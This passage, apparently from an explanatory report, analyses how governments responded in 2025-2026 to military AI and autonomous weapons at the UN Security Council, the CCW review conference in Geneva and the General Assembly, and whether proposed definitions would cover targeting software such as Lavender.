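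Pakistan seems to have been most concerned about nuclear weapons. It wanted decisions about their use to stay strictly under human control and asked for limits on the arms race, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). The article's summary also includes the line about proving grounds, but the words are almost certainly Guterres's. Ambassador Syed Haider Shah added that nobody should ever use AI to target nuclear command, control and communication systems, according to Haberler's *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı* (2026). Guterres had warned against building AI into those systems, while Shah was talking about AI that helps an enemy attack them. The danger is that a government afraid of losing its ability to order a nuclear strike might order one early.

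India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). He also said AI tools and satellite imagery could help the UN anticipate crises. "Oversight" can be weaker than "control", since someone can oversee a process without approving each step.

These responses commit governments to little. The Israeli military and US Central Command already say that people make the final decision, so both could endorse human control without changing how they approve strikes. Guterres did not define "human control", which made it easier for states to agree with him.

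Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further in September 2025 than Guterres did a year later. He said armies in the wars then under way had so many urgent targets that "human fingers even today are often not on the triggers", according to the UN's automatic transcript, and that people had had to outsource the task to AI. He named no army or weapon, and there are too few plausible reports of machines choosing their own targets to support "often".

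### Blaming a rival

Other governments accepted that AI had changed war but said the problem was who was using it. In September 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said AI helped his country defend itself, for example in air defence and against Russian jamming, while Russia used it to kill and destroy. He said the user's intent mattered, not the capability. He warned that Russia might pass its battlefield experience with AI to North Korea or Iran, and thought this was probably already happening, though he gave no evidence. In the same speech, he offered to share Ukraine's experience with its allies.

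Latvia sided with Ukraine. Its foreign minister, Baiba Braže, said AI could be used in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, as in Ukraine, or by an aggressor, as in Russia. She wanted guiding principles for military AI but did not want to halt progress. President Edgars Rinkēvičs represented Latvia at the debate it arranged in November 2026. He began his statement, *Valsts prezidenta Edgara Rinkēviča paziņojums Latvijas Republikas vārdā* (2026), by thanking Guterres for his address.

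Humanitarian law puts the same duties on both sides of a war, whoever attacked first, so intent matters much less once fighting has started than when lawyers ask whether a country may go to war. A detector that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle is equally dangerous to the passengers whether an aggressor or a defender launched the drone. Sybiha quoted President Volodymyr Zelensky, who had asked for global rules on AI in weapons and called them as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear arms. Sybiha did not claim that self-defence removes the need for rules.

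Maxim Ryzhenkov, the foreign minister of Russia's ally Belarus, accused Western countries in September 2025 of trying to shut others out of AI and gain a military advantage. He compared this to a new curtain, made of silicon, and said AI had to stay under human control. Fu complained more mildly in November 2026, opposing "technological barriers" and the use of a technological lead to violate other states' sovereignty. He named no country, but he was probably referring to American limits on the export of advanced chips to China.

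Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, used an image similar to Guterres's in September 2025, when he said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. But he was speaking about AI in general, and mainly about Africa's small share of the world's data storage and internet access. Yemen's vice-president, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, pointed to the technology that the Houthis, the armed movement his government is fighting, had used against ships in the Red Sea. He warned of what could happen if AI reached terrorists, but did not claim that the Houthis already had it.

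### Opposing new rules or talking about something else

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council in November 2026 that the foundations of international security still held despite the change in technology. He listed these foundations as the UN Charter, international law, humanitarian law, the responsibility of states, political settlements and multilateral cooperation, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026). He added that AI, drones and modern data processing could not build bridges between the parties to a conflict.

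Guterres would agree with nearly all of that. But if existing law is enough, states don't need a new treaty, so the argument also suits a government that had just spent a week in Geneva blocking negotiations on one. Nebenzya's reported remarks do not mention targeting.

The United States was much blunter in September 2025. Its representative said the country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He warned that too much regulation would stifle innovation and make it more likely that somebody would use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He was talking about AI as a whole, but Xinhua reported that Guterres's November speech also asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. It is hard to see how a government with that position could accept such a framework.

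Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the 2025 debate that the only way forward was "resilience". France's delegate said countries must use AI to promote peace and the common good. The United Nations summary, which gives each of them only a sentence or two, does not show either discussing targeting. The two countries' positions in Geneva are more revealing because they had a text to accept or refuse there.

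### How Russia could stop the Geneva talks

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. The convention has 128 parties and covers weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members had been discussing autonomous weapons for 13 years, and at the conference they had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on them, as about 100 countries wanted.

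They would have won an ordinary vote easily, but the CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Consensus is a little weaker than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. Still, any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. The rule applies to procedure as well as to treaties, so delegates had to agree on an agenda before they could formally discuss weapons.

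Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Russia's complaint was about the European Union's right to speak. The EU attends as an observer, while its member states are parties in their own right. In his view, many delegations had come to see the EU as disruptive and hypocritical because it spoke forcefully about Ukraine but was fairly quiet about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. This was not Russia's stated reason for objecting.

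Delegates got around the obstacle by talking informally all week. The conference had met to review the convention, but by Rauf's account it could not do so because it never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. The dispute also took time that supporters of a treaty needed. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore weaken it without arguing about autonomous weapons.

### What each side wanted

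Russia opposed binding rules, and two anonymous EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted them (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Both diplomats came from one side of the talks. NPR also reported that the United States had proposed spending five more years discussing non-binding guidelines.

| Who | Kind of rules | Timetable |
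|---|---|---|
| ICRC, with support from Guterres and Pope Leo | Legally binding | Draft within a year |
| France | A "hybrid document", partly binding | Not reported |
| Germany | An "international instrument", but not a binding protocol | Not reported |
| United States | Optional guidelines | Five more years of talks |
| Russia | Blocked formal negotiations | None |
| Final decision | An instrument that could be binding or optional | Experts report in 2028 |

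Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* reported that countries that already have the technology are reluctant to restrict themselves. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. These countries are reluctant because they fear a rival will cheat, which is hard to rule out when permitted and banned drones can share the same hardware. Inspectors could count missiles, but they might have to read a drone's code to tell whether it is banned, and an army could install different code the next day.

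The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm determine who lives or dies crosses a moral line, and that better technology can't fix this. Her argument answers people who expect accurate machines to solve the problem, but it doesn't address the fear that states would cheat on a ban. Still, CCW members have agreed to ban a weapon before any army had used it widely. In 1995 they prohibited, by consensus, lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies lost little by giving up such lasers, whereas drones that can attack through jamming are already valuable to both Russia and Ukraine.

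Supporters of a treaty also argued that waiting would make the problem harder to solve. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors could easily buy or build autonomous weapons. A treaty between governments would not bind such groups directly. It might oblige governments to control exports or prosecute sellers, but many of the parts are ordinary commercial computers and cameras, which no one is likely to ban.

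### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 on the Saturday morning. States would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, and a group of government experts would report back in 2028. According to Rauf, the text omits the word "negotiate", and Russia insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used in his appeal to the conference five days earlier. The text also does not specify whether the instrument would be legally binding.

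The wording is still slightly stronger than before, because the experts' task is now to write the instrument itself. Since 2023 it had been to draw up *elements* of one, without deciding what kind it would be. Tired negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament talks could still work.

But the consensus rule will apply to the instrument too, so any party can delay it in 2028 as Russia delayed the agenda in 2026. Governments do not have to agree by the date set for the experts' report. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted binding rules, softened their demands in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. One campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger", and the ICRC said it regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty.

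Three days later in New York, Guterres was therefore asking for something the CCW had just declined to do. He told Council members that they had "a special duty" to stop technological competition from destabilising peace, according to Global Issues. The Council had created an informal group of experts on technology, which first met on 18 November, during the Geneva talks. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, had suggested in 2025 that the Council could take the lead in writing rules for AI in war. Such an effort would face the same opposition, because Russia and the United States can each veto the Council's resolutions.

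### The General Assembly vote

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how widely governments support an idea, even when a few powerful ones oppose it. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The date suggests this was the vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends its drafts to the full Assembly, normally for a second vote in December.

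With 163 votes in favour and five against, at most 25 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey were not among the five opponents, so each voted yes, abstained or missed the vote. The EU diplomats said that all four resisted binding rules in Geneva a few weeks later. If any of the four voted yes, the 163 votes overstate the support for a binding treaty. Such a vote would not necessarily be hypocritical, because a government can want negotiations on rules and still want the rules to be voluntary.

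Belarus's vote is harder to reconcile with Ryzhenkov's earlier statement to the Council that AI must remain under human control, because Belarus opposed talks on rules for the weapons most likely to escape that control. It may have objected to the forum or the wording, since governments sometimes vote against a text they partly agree with.

In December 2023, the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It affirmed that such weapons must comply with the laws of war but was less demanding than the 2026 text, so the rise from 152 votes to 163 is not a reliable measure of growing support. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2026 one. India was among the four opponents in 2023 but not among the five in 2026.

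### A treaty outside the CCW

General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind anyone, but the 100 or so countries that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves. Rauf says they are increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW stays blocked. He thinks much depends on whether the next two years of talks produce anything and whether the supporters have the will to move the talks elsewhere.

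The model for negotiating outside the CCW is the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. CCW members could not agree to ban them, so Norway started separate talks in 2007, and more than 100 countries adopted a ban the following year. No single government could block the treaty, but the United States, Russia, Israel and Ukraine never joined it, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their current war.

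A treaty on autonomous weapons without those four countries would leave out the armies whose systems prompted most of the concern. It might still affect them, because drone makers buy parts and software from many countries, and members could agree not to supply the banned weapons. But some of the treaty's likely supporters are preparing for a possible war with Russia. In December 2025, Latvia left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines for that reason, which suggests that governments may reconsider a ban they have signed when they feel threatened.

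### Whether a treaty would cover software like Lavender

The Geneva talks dealt with lethal autonomous weapons, not decision support. The term generally means a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets "without requiring separate human authorization for each attack", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. A draft that the CCW's experts discussed in 2025 used a similar working definition, describing a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks.

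Read literally, neither definition covers Lavender, the Gospel or Maven, because an officer authorises each attack, however quickly.

On a broader reading of the definition, approval by what the ICRC called a "human rubber stamp" does not count as intervention. The best reason for this reading is that otherwise a government could avoid the treaty by adding an "approve" button to a fully autonomous weapon and ordering a soldier to press it every time.

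The two readings give these results:

| System | Who authorises the attack | Literal reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, as officers described it | An officer, sometimes in about 20 seconds | Not covered | Covered if approval was a formality |
| Maven | An officer, according to the US military | Not covered | Depends on how carefully staff check |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot, before lock-on | Not covered | Probably not covered |
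| Drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia | People chose the station, and software probably chose what to hit there | Arguable | Covered |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks alone | Nobody, for the particular target | Covered | Covered |

The literal reading seems legally stronger. The 2025 draft covers only systems that both select and engage a target without human intervention, and in Gaza people flew the aircraft and released the bombs. Even if nobody had really checked the name, it would be a stretch to call the whole chain of officers, planners and pilots a weapon. The broad reading would also make the same software legal or illegal depending on how tired or rushed the officer was. Governments that resist a narrow treaty are unlikely to accept one that lets outsiders judge the quality of each approval.

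The petrol station case shows that even the literal definition is open to dispute. Russia could say that its operators authorised an attack on the station and that the drone merely aimed. A critic could reply that the target was whatever the software picked out when it arrived, and that nobody had approved that target. Who is right depends on whether "a target" means the site or the object, and negotiators would have to settle this if they wanted the treaty to cover the best-documented case so far.

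The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has asked for slightly broader rules. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people, "either by design or in practice", and weapons whose functions and effects their users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control, according to Global Issues. Lavender would fail that standard if an officer using it couldn't explain why it gave a man a high rating. But the standard applies to weapons, so someone would first have to establish that a program for rating people counts as a weapon.

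Piloted drones would be outside the treaty on either reading. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures that NPR cited. Deen's article also begins with autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and Africa's civil wars. But most strike drones have a pilot who picks the target, and an army can kill many civilians with them without using AI. A ban on autonomous weapons would do little to prevent those deaths. Humanitarian law already forbids pilots to aim at civilians.

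At least one government has asked for rules specifically on decision support tools. In September 2025, Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, told the Council that countries needed to guarantee accountability for the use of AI, "especially in decision support tools". Governments have discussed such tools mainly in voluntary processes. All EU member states endorsed a 2024 declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which came out of talks that South Korea and the Netherlands hosted. According to the EU diplomats, South Korea was also among the countries that resisted binding rules in Geneva.
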